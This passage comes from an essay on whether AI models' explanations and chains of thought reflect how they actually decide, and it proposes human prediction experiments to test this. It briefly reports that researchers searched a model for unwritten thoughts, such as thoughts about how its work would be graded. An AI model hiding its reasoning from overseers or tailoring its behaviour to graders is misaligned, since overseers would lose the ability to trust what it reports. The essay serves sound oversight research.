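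Anthropic does not seem to treat its models' visible reasoning as a complete record either. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, the company said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its 2026 constitution sets out the aim that Claude be open about its reasoning, but this doesn't show how open Claude is. According to Karvonen and colleagues, for its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used tools that look inside the model to search for thoughts it had not written down, such as thoughts about how someone would grade its work. The company was cautious about most of the findings. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, added in August that models often behave in ways hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought.

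### Putting explanations to people

To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the prediction test with many more people and with current models. They could randomly assign participants to see a model's answer alone, the answer with the model's own explanation, the answer with an equally long explanation from another model that gave the same answer, or the model's chain of thought. Everyone would then predict the model's answers to changed questions, say how sure they were, and decide which answers to accept without checking.

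If people did better with the model's own explanation than with the other model's, the explanation would be giving them information about that model in particular. If both explanations helped equally, people would be learning how a sensible model decides, which is useful but doesn't require the model to have self-knowledge. If people's confidence rose a lot but their accuracy rose only slightly, as in Hong and Roth's study, developers would have a reason to shorten explanations or show them less prominently.

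Researchers should ask about both ordinary decisions and strange behaviour whose cause they have already found by changing the prompt. They should report the two sets of results separately, because an average could hide that explanations help people with easy predictions but mislead them about hard ones. For chains of thought, they should also ask readers what would change the final answer, rather than the next sentence, and have them judge some human-written reasoning in the same way. If readers did just as badly with the human reasoning, the difficulty would come from the task rather than from how AI models use language.
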